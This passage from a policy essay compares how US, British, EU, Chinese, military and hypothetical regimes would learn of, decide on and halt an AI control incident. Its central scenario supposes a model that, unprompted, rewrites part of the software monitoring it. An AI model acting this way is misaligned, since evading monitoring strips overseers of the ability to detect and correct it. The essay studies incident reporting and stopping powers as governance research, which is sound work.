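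The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is an earlier and less encouraging precedent. Congress created it in 1946 and required the executive to keep it fully informed. It became one of the strongest promoters of nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A specialised AI committee could similarly grow close to the industry, especially if its members came from states with many data centres. It also could not order a halt, and its powers to expose a failure, cut off funding or write a law would all take longer to use than most incidents last.

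### Who checks the government's own AI programmes

The arrangements described so far are meant mainly for companies. A military or intelligence programme could lose control of a model in the same ways, and that model could have access to more dangerous tools.

The rules governing the state's own AI are patchy. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, rewritten in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It also requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive covers weapons, so it would not obviously apply to an AI agent that writes code on a military research network. The White House budget office told civilian agencies in April 2025 to test high-impact AI before relying on it, but exempted national security systems. The EU's AI Act likewise excludes AI used only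 for military, defence or national security purposes.

Congress's defence law for 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including systems that could match people at most intellectual tasks. The committee's members are the department's own leaders, so it can plan but can hardly act as an outside check. The October guidance could apply to a government laboratory that trains agents, although it was written to help the "frontier SI industry".

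Inspectors general investigate departments from within, and the congressional committees for intelligence and the armed services provide a check from outside. The law requires the executive to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". Both depend on someone knowing there is something to report. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

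The military buys many of its models from the same companies that sell to the public, so tests on the commercial versions give it some protection. But these tests cannot show how a model will behave after the military retrains it, connects it to secret networks and removes restrictions the developer built in.

Nuclear weapons offer a better model of outside oversight. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to examine the Energy Department's weapons sites. The board is a civilian body with security-cleared engineers. It cannot give orders, but it sends recommendations to the energy secretary, who must publicly accept or reject them, except where material is secret. A similar board for military and intelligence AI could review the most capable programmes without revealing what they do. Its recommendations would at least create a written record that an official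 had been warned.

### One Friday in each system

Suppose that at 4 pm on a Friday, an independent evaluator working inside an American company finds that a model has rewritten part of the software that monitors it. The company uses the model only for its own research. Nobody told the model to make the change, and the change affects no outside computers. The evaluator does not yet know whether the model has done anything else.

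This is an SI control incident under the October guidance, even though it harmed no one outside the company. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the company should first stop the agents, then make any reports the law requires, including to CISA and law enforcement, and only then share details voluntarily with CAISSI and the NSA. In this case, the law may not require a report.

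| System | Who hears, and when | Who decides | Who can order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States today | The company on Friday; CAISSI and the NSA if the company chooses | The company | The company; no official clearly can |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce by 4 pm on Monday, if the event counts as a loss of control | The commerce secretary | The secretary, if catastrophe is imminent |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce within 72 hours of a finished assessment, if it finds an imminent risk | Commerce, then a judge | A federal judge |
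| Britain | AISI at once, if its own staff are doing the testing; then ministers | The company | Ministers, only in a grave emergency |
| European Union | The AI Office, if it asks or the event counts as serious | The company | The Commission, if the model is also on the European market |
| China | Probably whichever agency the company usually deals with | Unclear | In practice, probably several agencies |
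| Independent agency with a stopping power | Its duty officer on Friday, directly from the evaluator | The agency's engineers and its head | The agency's head, with a judge to confirm within days |
| US military programme | The chain of command; others if someone reports it | The official running the programme | That official's superiors, up to the president |

In most of these systems the company decides what happens over the weekend. That is reasonable for the first hour, because only its staff can stop the agents quickly, but less so on Saturday, when the company has to decide whether to restart a model its researchers depend on and nobody outside the company knows about the decision.

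Under Anthropic's draft, if the assessment took a week, the deadline for telling Commerce would be the second Monday, ten days after the discovery. Notice would come sooner under the FRONTIER Act, but one altered piece of software would probably not prove that a catastrophe was imminent. The secretary would have to ask someone technical, and on a Monday evening that would probably be CAISSI.

The independent agency looks best in the table partly because it is hypothetical. A real one would make mistakes, and halting a company's research for a weekend over a harmless software bug would be expensive. Frequent false alarms might also lead companies to give evaluators less access. Congress could reduce the cost of these mistakes by limiting the agency's first order to the affected model and to a few days.

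Under any of these systems, the evaluator needs a legal right to call a government duty officer on Friday afternoon without the company's permission. If a confidentiality agreement prevents that call, the choice of office makes little difference.
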